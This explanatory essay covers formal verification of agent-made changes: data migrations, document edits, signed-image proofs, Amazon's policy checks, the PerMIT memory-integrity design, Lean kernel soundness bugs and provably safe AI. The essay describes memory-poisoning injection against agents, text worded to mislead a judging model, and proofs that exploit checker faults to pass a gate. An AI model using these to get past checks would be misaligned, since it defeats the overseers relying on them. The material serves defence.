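Commercial contracts often require the parties to "cooperate in good faith", which is as hard to formalise as "do no harm". Narrower rules, such as answering every proposal within 60 seconds and never withdrawing an accepted offer, leave gaps too. An agent could obey both rules and still prevent any decision by replying to every proposal after 59 seconds with another request for information. A ban on repeated questions would stop this, but it would also stop an agent that needs to know more.

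*Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the parties appoint an "expert", either a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, to make final judgments that no formula can express. In the travel contract, an expert rates the hotels. The agent can prove that the expert gave a hotel at least a 7, but not that the family will like it, and a hotel could word its description to impress the model. An expert judging whether agents acted in good faith would be even easier to mislead, because much of its evidence would be messages written by those agents.

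## What can be proved about a change to text, images or stored data?

Besides changing software, agents move customer records into new tables, revise policies, crop photographs and update their own stored memory. A machine can check a rule about such a change if the rule refers only to things that are explicit in the data, such as records, sections or pixels. Database tables meet this condition best, while prose is the hardest case because people mostly care about what a text means.

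### Moving records without losing any

A database's *schema* describes its tables, their columns and the kind of value each column holds. *Integrity constraints* are rules the data must always satisfy, such as that every order belongs to an existing customer. A *migration* changes the schema and converts the existing data to fit it.

To prove that a migration M loses nothing, it is enough to find a reverse conversion R such that, for every database D that satisfies the constraints:

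R(M(D)) = D

If M turned two different databases into the same one, R could not recover both.

Suppose a shop keeps this table, and an agent proposes to split it in two:

| Order | Customer | Email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria | home address |
| 2 | Maria | work address |

One new table lists each order with its customer, and the other lists each customer with an email address. To reverse the split, R joins the tables by matching customers. Both new tables have two rows, and every value is still there. But each order matches both of Maria's addresses, so the join produces four rows, and nobody can tell which address belonged to which order.

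The migration is safe if a constraint allows each customer only one address. Joining the new tables then returns every original row, because each table holds one half of it. The join also adds no extra rows. If it produces a row with order o, customer c and address e, the old table had a row with o and c, and the address in that row must be e because c has only one address. This proof holds for every database that meets the constraint, whereas comparing row counts would have missed Maria's problem.

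Many useful migrations have no reverse, as *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (2020) points out. If a company deletes birth dates on purpose, the rule has to be narrower. It could require that R can recover everything except the birth dates.

The new database must also obey the constraints. In *Functorial Data Migration* (2010), a constraint can require two paths through the tables to lead to the same record. *Categorical Data Integration for Computational Science* (2019) applies this to a database of chemical reactions, where reversing a reaction twice must give the original reaction. It describes a plausible migration that would break this rule for one reaction. A language called CQL rejects the migration by analysing how the old schema maps to the new one, before any data moves.

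A lossless migration can still be wrong. If an agent swaps the columns for billing and delivery addresses, swapping them back recovers everything, but until then the shop sends parcels to the wrong addresses. A proof that the shop's software gives the same answers before and after the migration would rule this out. *Verifying Equivalence of Database-Driven Applications* (Wang, Dillig and colleagues, 2017) constructs such proofs using an invariant that relates the old database to the new one. Its tool, Mediator, proves that corresponding updates preserve the invariant and that corresponding queries give the same results while it holds. Mediator verified 20 of 21 examples from textbooks and real web applications, after they were translated into the tool's own language.

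*Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026) combines both requirements in a design for AI-generated database systems. The stored form must correspond to exactly one database, and the system must return a permitted result for every supported query on every valid database. In practice, developers often check less than this. *A Model-Driven Approach to Database Migration with a Unified Data Model* (2026) tests migrations by converting schemas back and forth and running representative queries, and acknowledges that this doesn't prove every query will return the same results.

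### Editing one section of a document

A *frame condition* states what a change must leave untouched. Suppose an agent may edit only section 3 of a company's privacy policy. The frame condition is that for every section i other than 3:

new section i = old section i

The gate can compare hashes of these sections before and after the edit. It should also check the number and order of the sections, or the agent could add a new one at the end.

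This check is useful because language models may reword text they should leave alone. *LGMT* (2026), a tool for testing how well models reason, rewrites part of a logic puzzle and uses a solver to confirm that the new formulas are equivalent to the old ones. If a model then translated the whole puzzle back into English, it might also paraphrase the unchanged statements. LGMT therefore marks the changed statements and has the model rewrite only those.

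A frame condition doesn't restrict what happens inside section 3. Suppose the section contains the sentence "Staff must not share customer records with other companies", and the agent changes "must not" to "may". The hashes of the other sections still match, the document has the right structure, and the new sentence is grammatical. A gate could require a person to review every change to words like "must", "may" and "not", but this rule would miss a change from "prohibited" to "permitted".

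An edit to section 3 can also change what the other sections mean. Section 3 might define "customer", and the agent might narrow that definition to people who bought something this year. A promise in section 5 to delete customers' data on request would then cover fewer people, even though section 5 is still identical byte for byte.

### Cropping a signed photograph

Some cameras from Sony, Leica and Nikon can sign a photograph when they take it. The signature is valid only for that exact image, so even a harmless crop invalidates it.

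The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for attaching a signed record of an image's origin and editing history. When someone crops a photograph, the editing software adds an entry and signs the new version. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) explain in *HyperVerITAS* that readers then have to trust the editing software and how it protects its signing key. A dishonest program could remove a person from the picture, record only a crop, and still produce a valid signature.

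Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the editor. The publisher reveals the edited image J and the edit T, but keeps the original image I and the camera's signature σ secret. The proof shows that the publisher knows an I and a σ for which:

J = T(I), and σ is the camera's valid signature on I

For example, a camera signs a photograph of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40. The publisher crops it to the middle two pixels and publishes 20 and 30. The proof shows that a camera signed a row of four pixels whose second and third are 20 and 30. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, which means it reveals nothing else about the original, so the first and last pixels stay hidden. If the publisher changes 30 to 31, the published pixels no longer match the signed original, and the publisher can't produce a valid proof.

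Naveh and Tromer built an early system of this kind, PhotoProof, in 2016. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), it supports cropping, flipping, rotation and changes in brightness, among other edits. But it was practical only for tiny images and was tested on images of 128 × 128 pixels. *ZK-IMG* (2022) could handle high-definition images on ordinary hardware. It also lets a publisher post a proof and a hash of the edited image and release the image later, for example once an operation is no longer secret. Readers can then check that the photograph is at least as old as the post.

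Photographs from modern cameras are much larger than high-definition images. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) handles 30-megapixel photographs, with proofs that take less than a second to check. Greiner and colleagues report, however, that producing the proofs required 75 to 120 GB of memory. The fastest version of VerITAS took about 13.6 minutes to prove a conversion to greyscale, even though the part of the proof about the signature covered only one of the three colour channels.

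Greiner and colleagues' system proved a crop of a 33-megapixel image in 6.6 minutes on a laptop, using 27 GB of memory. On the same laptop, VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels. Greiner and colleagues extended the VerITAS code to all three colour channels for this comparison, and its original developers might have done so more efficiently.

A correct proof can still reveal too much about the original image. Software that converts a photograph to greyscale has to round the brightness of each pixel, and VerITAS publishes the rounding errors as part of its proof. Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could combine these errors with the grey image to reconstruct much of the original. Their system keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small.

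If cropping is the only permitted edit, a *redactable* signature is enough. The signer signs a document in pieces, so that anyone can remove some pieces and readers can still verify the rest. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to photographs. The camera signs each small block of pixels together with its position, and a newspaper adds up the signatures of the blocks it keeps. The sum is the same size however large the crop is. The camera uses a new key for each image, which stops anyone from inserting a block from another photograph.

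Proofs can also hide private details in a C2PA record, which may show exactly where someone took a picture. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, replace the location with a proof that it lies within a certain distance of a public landmark. Their proofs take seconds to make and milliseconds to check.

Neither a C2PA record nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the scene was real. A camera signs whatever reaches its sensor, so someone can display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it. The photograph has a valid signature, and the publisher can prove that the final image is a crop of it. Cropping can also mislead, for example by removing the film crew from a photograph of an actor crying so that it looks like news.

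### Checking claims against written rules

A checker can compare rows or pixels directly, but it has to translate prose into logic first. In Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, language models turn a company's policy document into rules for an SMT solver, and people can correct the rules. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

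*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, illustrates this with a park's admission fees. The low-season ticket costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can also buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, but their discount then falls to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no.

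Without credits, the chatbot is right:

37.50 × 0.60 + 10 = 32.50, or $35.75 with tax

With 15 credits, which cost $9, the ticket is affordable:

37.50 × 0.75 + 10 − 15 + 9 = 32.125, or $35.34 with tax

The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer. But the result depends on the translation of "the final expense". If the tax applies to the price before credits, the second total rises to $35.94 and the chatbot was right. Agreement between three models doesn't show which reading the park intended.

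### How accurate are Amazon's checks?

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Amazon's researchers published a similar figure, 99.4%, but for an unusual measure that they call soundness:

1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The system approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, so 99.4% of its decisions avoided that error. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The system approved only 179 answers, of which 94.4% were correct, and failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct ones. By the usual definition of accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, it scored about 42%.

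An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that wrong approvals do the most harm, and that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. That makes sense for a cautious gate. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge with extended reasoning, approved 55% of the correct answers, while Amazon's system approved 14.9%. Of Claude's approvals, 92.7% were right, compared with 94.4% for Amazon's system, which is a small difference for someone deciding whether to trust an approved answer. The solver's main advantage may be that people can inspect the rules behind its result.

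Nearly all the researchers worked at AWS, and their test set isn't public. They created the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition, so chatbots' real mistakes may look different. They also used policy rules that nobody had corrected by hand. In a separate test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised approvals of correct statements from 11 to 20 out of 44. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, but the test included only 18 wrong statements, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be substantial.

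Even the answers that such tests treat as correct can be doubtful. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined benchmarks for translating English requirements into temporal logic and removed 48.43% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

An approval also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might approve this if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block the answer.

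### "Same meaning" and "not misleading"

A gate for documents would ideally check that a rewritten text means the same as the original. Logical equivalence is too loose a test, because it only requires that each statement imply the other. "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem are both provable, so in ordinary mathematics each implies the other, but they don't mean the same thing. Requiring identical words is too strict, because it forbids any rewriting.

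A useful definition would have to lie somewhere in between, depending on the purpose. "Nine in ten patients survive this operation" and "one in ten patients dies" give a statistician the same information, but a hospital might still object if an agent replaced one with the other in a leaflet, because the wording may affect patients' decisions. Even if people agreed on how to translate text into first-order logic, no program could decide equivalence for every pair of formulas, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936.

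"Not misleading" is harder to define because it depends on what readers infer. Suppose a shop writes that no customer has ever returned its new kettle. The sentence is true if the shop hasn't sold any, and a checker with access to the sales records would approve it. To detect that the sentence is misleading, the checker would need a model of what readers already believe and what they will conclude, which varies from reader to reader.

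As with "do no harm", people can write narrower rules instead. For example, a summary must keep every amount and deadline, and a claim about returns must state how many items the shop has sold. A machine can check whether a text follows these rules once it has extracted the claims correctly.

### Controlling where an agent's memories can go

The notes that AI agents keep between sessions are mostly prose. An attacker can put a false statement on a web page, such as "the supplier's new account number is 999", and an agent that stores it may pay the wrong account a month later. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a system that controls how stored statements can affect the agent, without trying to prove that they are true.

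PerMIT trusts only what the user typed and exact values that someone has confirmed. A separate model with no access to tools reads the untrusted memories. The main agent receives only a label for each memory, and can't read the content until a confirmation gate has displayed it and the user, or a model standing in for the user, has approved it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement:

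- *Action Integrity*: every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as a payment service, is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool.
- *Reasoning Integrity*: suppose two runs have the same user input, trusted memory and random choices, but different untrusted memories. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent behaves identically.

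Reasoning Integrity resembles noninterference, with an exception for whatever passes through the gate. Account number 999 can therefore reach the payment service only if someone approves it, in which case the attacker gets the money even though both theorems still hold.

An approval also remains valid after the task it was given for, because it applies to a value and a tool, not to a particular task or time. If a user approves an account for a €20 payment and later types €2,000 for a different bill, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent sending €2,000 to the first account.

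The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant instructions in memory for a later session. No attack succeeded on any of four main models when language models made the decisions at the gate. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases when the gate approved everything, and in up to 80% with some undefended memory systems. Some models were less useful with the protection. GPT-5.4 scored 79% for usefulness when it checked its own memories, compared with 99% for the best undefended memory. The researchers haven't yet tested attackers who keep rewording their text until the model at the gate approves it.

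Lean has checked both theorems, but only for a model of the memory interface for one user. The proofs about sharing memories between users exist only on paper. Jiang and colleagues list ten differences between the Lean model and their full written design:

1. The Lean model treats the separate reader as part of the attacker. This makes the theorems stronger.
2. It fixes the choices of the user and the attacker in advance, by the number of the event. A written argument extends the result to people who react to what they see.
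3. In the two runs that Reasoning Integrity compares, the attacker can freely choose what gets pasted in. This also makes the theorem stronger.
4. The Lean proof of Reasoning Integrity covers runs that start with the same approved memories, or none. Only the written proof covers a comparison that begins partway through.
5. If one label stands for several values, the user selects one, and only that value goes through. The Lean model of a full run leaves out batch processing.
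6. If a tool call is aborted, the full design keeps the values already approved for it, but the Lean model doesn't. Only the written proof covers this case.
7. The Lean model records some extra details of each decision, such as which item the user selected.
8. If a selection is outside the displayed list, the Lean model uses the first item.
9. It represents data more simply, for example by storing bytes as lists of whole numbers.
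10. It covers two optional protections only at the gate, and leaves out some bookkeeping rules for shared memory.

Most of these differences look harmless, but numbers 2, 4, 5 and 6 leave part of the argument for people to check. No machine has checked that the Lean model matches the written design, and the theorems assume that the running software follows that design. The Lean files are available only on request until the paper is published.

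Writing the Lean proof exposed three mistakes in the design. In one, the agent would have received an acknowledgement whenever someone pasted in untrusted text, so an attacker could have influenced the agent without anything appearing at the gate. This would have made Reasoning Integrity false. The corrected design sends the acknowledgement elsewhere.

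## What must be trusted that the proof does not cover?

Even if PerMIT's software follows its design exactly, its users still rely on Lean to check the proofs, a compiler to translate the program, and a processor to run it, all correctly. These belong to the trusted base, and components of each kind have failed before.

### The proof checker

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule applied repeatedly to a whole number. The rule halves an even number, and triples an odd number and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

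On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that had no gaps and that Lean accepted, but it was wrong. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. Lean lets users define new data types inside other types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. For some of these types, the kernel dropped part of the definition before checking it. A badly formed expression in the dropped part could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any statement can be proved.

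On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the fault, because Lean's front end checks the dropped part before it reaches the kernel. But a program inside a proof can send definitions straight to the kernel. Lean (2026) warned that such a proof could even get past Comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

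This was one of several kernel faults that summer. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, that fault did not affect Comparator. Lean's August 2026 release notes list three more confirmed faults, one of which did affect Comparator. The September 2026 release notes list another three, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. In less than two months, the developers fixed eight faults that made it possible to prove false statements.

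Similarly, in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, which is decades older than the current version of Lean. A kernel can evidently still have faults after years of heavy use, perhaps because honest users rarely write the strange definitions that expose them.

These faults are a small risk for a team that checks its own proofs. Selsam's three, for example, all need a deliberately constructed input. The risk is greater for a deployment gate because it receives proofs from agents that may try anything the checker accepts. The gate's operators should therefore install kernel fixes quickly and then recheck its stored proofs with the repaired kernel. Proofs that never relied on the fault will normally still pass.

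Developers can also make the kernel check more. Since September, Lean's kernel has checked certain rules that it generates itself and previously accepted without checking. Developers can instead give the kernel less to do. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discusses the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. Researchers have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

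### Do several checkers solve the problem?

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that the official kernel dropped, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated fault that let the bad expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and the current version already had the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

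The usual argument for using several checkers is that they are unlikely to accept the same bad proof, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But kernels can share mistakes. A third kernel, lean4lean, also had the July fault because its developers had ported the relevant code from the official kernel. One of the September faults was in both the official kernel and nanoda.

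An attacker can also choose the proof. A single proof can exploit a different fault in each of two kernels, as Kumar's did, so the kernels don't need to share a fault. The calculation therefore works much better for accidents than for attacks.

Even so, additional kernels make an attack harder. The current nanoda rejects the July proof, and the developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the September fault that nanoda shared. A gate that required up-to-date versions of all three kernels to accept a proof would probably have stopped both. Lean FRO runs a public site where anyone can submit a kernel. Kernels written from scratch offer more protection than ports.

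The time and computing power needed for checking are manageable. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that nanoda checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 28 minutes, using 80 parallel threads, and that all the kernels accepted it. Dozens of people had also compiled the proof, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched the original byte for byte.

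### The compiler

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function for extracting part of a text, whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. Given a request for one byte at a position far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire text.

Lean also lets a proof run compiled code and trust the result. One could therefore prove from the definition that the piece was empty and from the compiled code that it wasn't, then use the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. An axiom audit would have caught this, because trusting the compiler adds an axiom. But an audit doesn't help with an ordinary program that calls the function, because the program could have a valid proof and still return the wrong text.

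One remedy is to verify the compiler. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including CompCert, by generating random programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, recounts that they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end. Another remedy is to prove the compiled program itself correct, as Google DeepMind did for Signal's library, although this requires a correct description of the processor. Teams that can do neither should at least test the compiled program, as Apple does.

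### Timing leaks

Sometimes compiled code gives the right answers but reveals a secret through the time it takes. Suppose a program compares a four-digit PIN with a guess, from left to right, and stops at the first wrong digit. Its specification is:

answer = yes exactly when guess = PIN

The program meets this specification, but it takes slightly longer to reject guesses with a correct first digit. An attacker who can measure the difference can find each digit in at most ten attempts, so they need at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

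The programmer can fix this by always comparing all four digits. But because the answer can't change after the first wrong digit, a compiler may put the early exit back to save time. Compilers are allowed to do this because the program still gives the same answers. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, calls this a systematic problem for cryptographic libraries. His company, Cryspen, tries to limit it through careful coding but doesn't guarantee that its compiled library is free of such leaks.

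A proof can cover timing if the specification mentions it. The usual approach extends noninterference by treating every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses as visible to an outsider. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a branch that depends on a secret key, a leak that such a proof would catch but tests and code review would miss. A proof about the source code is not enough, because the compiler can add branches afterwards, so some tools analyse assembly code, which is close to what the processor runs. Even then, the proof assumes that each instruction takes the same time whatever numbers it receives, which is not true of division on many processors.

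### lean-zip

A compiled program usually also depends on a runtime, the code that reserves memory and communicates with the operating system for the program. An experiment with the compression library lean-zip tested a proof, the runtime and some unverified code together.

Zlib is a C library that compresses data in countless programs. At Lean FRO, Kim Morrison had Claude convert it to Lean with little guidance and no special tools. According to kirancodes, ten agents did the work. They wrote a readable version in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and proved its main properties. De Moura's essay gives the most important theorem. For any data smaller than 1 GB (2³⁰ bytes) and any compression level:

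decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit was there only to make the proof easier for the agents, and by June 2026 the theorem instead used a limit that the caller chooses. When de Moura wrote, work was still in progress on an optimised version, which was to be proved equivalent to the readable one.

The theorem doesn't show that the library compresses anything or follows the zlib format, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The tests provide evidence of compression and compliance with the format. The theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip itself produced, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

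In spring 2026 kirancodes had Claude attack lean-zip by *fuzzing* it, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. First, kirancodes removed the theorems, documentation and optional links to the original C library. Claude didn't know that anyone had verified the code, so it had no reason to give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, such as gzip decompression and ZIP extraction. It started from 359 sample files, wrote 48 more by hand based on known zlib vulnerabilities, and used several tools that detect invalid memory access.

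After 105,823,818 executions, Claude had found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, verified or not. It had found two other bugs.

One was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For the largest possible n:

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit number stores as 23

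The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A small ZIP file labelled as containing an enormous file was enough to trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it also put other Lean programs at risk.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. It tried to reserve as much memory as the header stated, without checking the stated size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file.

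The result is encouraging, but it is not due to the proofs alone. Lean's design prevents most memory faults even in programs with no theorems, and Claude, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to the language. The experiment was also better at finding crashes than wrong output. It is better evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the value of proving that decompression reverses compression.

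The archive parser needs its own specification, or at least a check on the stated size. The runtime needs the kind of testing it got here, because no lean-zip proof could have revealed its bug.

### The libcrux dispute

It was fairly clear which parts of lean-zip had proofs. In February 2026, two groups of cryptographers began arguing over whether users of another library, libcrux, could tell which of its parts had proofs.

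Cryspen has verified parts of libcrux, its Rust library, but in late 2025 the library silently gave wrong outputs on some platforms. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, says the fault caused real decryption failures in the component that renews Signal's encryption keys. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic software, and on 5 February it published five further vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software asked whether verification researchers habitually promised too much.

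One of the five was in hpke-rs, a related library that numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter. The counter could return to zero, and the library would then reuse a value that must never occur twice with the same key. With some ciphers, this could let an attacker read messages or forge new ones.

Bhargavan replied a week later. He acknowledged two bugs and took personal responsibility for the one that caused the wrong outputs, which was in code that his test machines never ran. He argued that both were in unverified parts and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Libcrux was still in pre-release, and its documentation listed which modules had proofs. He did not mention hpke-rs.

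Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* answered with three errors in the specifications and proofs. (It refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs".) One concerns a step that turns a short number x of d bits back into a longer one. The standard multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round by cutting off the fraction, one first adds half the divisor. For d = 4, the divisor is 16, so the correct formula adds 8. The specification always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. For x = 0 the two formulas give:

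correct: (0 + 8) ÷ 16, cut off to 0

specification: (0 + 1,664) ÷ 16 = 104

The second specification left out a conversion between two representations of the same data, and a lemma implied that every 12-bit number fits into one bit.

In all three cases the Rust code was correct, so none of these errors gave a user a wrong result, and in that sense Bhargavan's claim holds. But correct code cannot be proved to match a wrong specification, and a false lemma cannot be proved at all, so anyone who had run these proofs in full would have noticed the errors. Symbolic Software found that the build system accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, even though the documentation listed them as fully verified. Bhargavan writes that every proposed change must re-verify all the code, which is hard to reconcile with those build files. Calling this code verified was therefore a mistake,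 even though the code was correct.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) says that Cryspen closed all four of its proposed fixes, and later says that Cryspen adopted them under its chief executive's name. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient while his team investigates. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the public sees verified cryptography.

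By June, Kobeissi's paper counted 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. It found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reported that the projects differed widely in how well they documented what their proofs cover and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. In April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had also criticised hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F\* for proof. If such a translator makes a mistake, the proof covers a program that differs from the original code.

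A deployment gate should generate its list of verified modules from the checks it has run, so that nobody has to update the documentation by hand.

### Hardware

In 1994, mathematicians and engineers learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Even a program proved correct would have given this wrong answer on that chip, because the proof would have assumed that the processor divides correctly.

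Processors can also leak secrets. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit how processors predict which branch a program will take and start executing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, where an attacker can detect them by timing memory accesses. Code that keeps secrets safe according to the processor's official description may therefore leak them on a real chip.

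Hardware designers can use proofs as well. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes work on Morello, an experimental Arm processor on which pointers can carry limits on which memory they may access. A team from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International used machine-checked proofs to establish key security properties of the architecture, the description that all conforming chips must follow. A flaw in the architecture would be in every such chip and probably impossible to fix after sale. The team also used the formal description to generate tests automatically. The manufacturer's circuits must still match the description, and even a correct chip can fail when it overheats or when radiation flips a bit.

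### The model of everything else

A proof also depends on assumptions about networks, disks, users and other programs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools.

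Many of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. For example, a real network may deliver the same packet twice, and in one system a duplicate could make the data inconsistent. The researchers built a toolkit that tests such assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The verified parts were sound, so testers could focus on the small amount of code around them.

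An assumption can also be true at release and become false later. A well-known example involves careful engineering analysis rather than a machine-checked proof. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose engineers had correctly worked out that a value related to that rocket's horizontal speed would always fit into a 16-bit number, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so the value became too large and the guidance system shut down. A formal proof based on Ariane 4's flight path would have been valid but would not have prevented the failure.

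Business software has less dramatic versions of this problem. Suppose a shop's verified refund program assumes that the payment provider states amounts in cents, and the provider switches to dollars. The program's code, hash and proof are unchanged, but the program now reads a 50-dollar payment as 50 cents. The shop's pre-deployment gate wouldn't run, because the shop hasn't proposed a change.

Changes outside the code therefore need their own precautions. The team can store each release's assumptions with its proof and have the program check them while it runs. The refund program could, for instance, compare each payment with the amount on the original invoice and stop if they differ. The company can also require approval when a supplier, database or operating system changes. But these precautions depend on someone having written the assumptions down, and people tend to leave out whatever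 they consider obvious.

### How do these faults compare with those in ordinary software?

HACL\*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped develop, has the longest record. Firefox and Linux use its code. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified F\* code, and the library also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, they twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified lines, usually on platforms that the developers didn't test. Bhargavan reports that large verified components stayed free of bugs. This is his account of his own work, but many outsiders have reviewed and tested the code.

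Comparisons with unverified software also support this. Yang and colleagues' random programs exposed more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, but none in CompCert's verified optimisation steps. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports multiple findings in ordinary zlib after a day's work by an AI model, while Claude found only two bugs in a longer attack on lean-zip. We can't quantify the difference, because the zlib test used another model and looked for a particular class of dangerous bug, and its details are still confidential.

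Bug counts also depend on how hard people look. The eight faults found in Lean's kernel in two months may mean that AI models have become good at finding them, not that the kernel got worse. Most ordinary software has never been searched as thoroughly.

Faults in the trusted base are rarer but can affect more people. A bug in the archive parser affects users of lean-zip, while a kernel fault can undermine any proof that a gate accepts from a stranger. The parts that need the closest attention are often small. HACL\* has 1,800 unverified lines, equal to about 1.3% of the generated code in size, which is few enough for reviewers to read in full.

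## Could such proofs guarantee that an AI system's actions are safe in the world?

The proofs about HACL\* concern what its code computes. Some researchers hope to go further and prove that an AI system, perhaps one more intelligent than any person, won't cause harm in the physical world. Such a proof needs a formal description of everything the system can affect, which may include pipes, viruses and people.

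### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the most ambitious case. They expect future AI systems to hack computers and manipulate people as well as the best humans can. But however intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false theorem, and a program of 300 lines can check a proof. (The kernel faults of 2026 show that a clever system might still get a false proof past a checker.)

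Their plan extends proof-carrying code to physical machines. Secure hardware inside a chip, a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check a proof before the machine acts, an arrangement they call a *provable contract*. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design and spread a deadly virus. The design software would release only designs with a safety proof, the data centre would run only certified programs, and neither the synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof. The terrorists would have to get past all of these checks.

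Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone could verify large neural networks directly, because their inner workings are too messy. They suggest using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI tools rewrite the results as ordinary code with a proof.

They also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. By this theorem, which is different from his 1931 theorem about unprovable statements, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety rule has no proof, there must be some way to break it, and a powerful hostile AI might find it.

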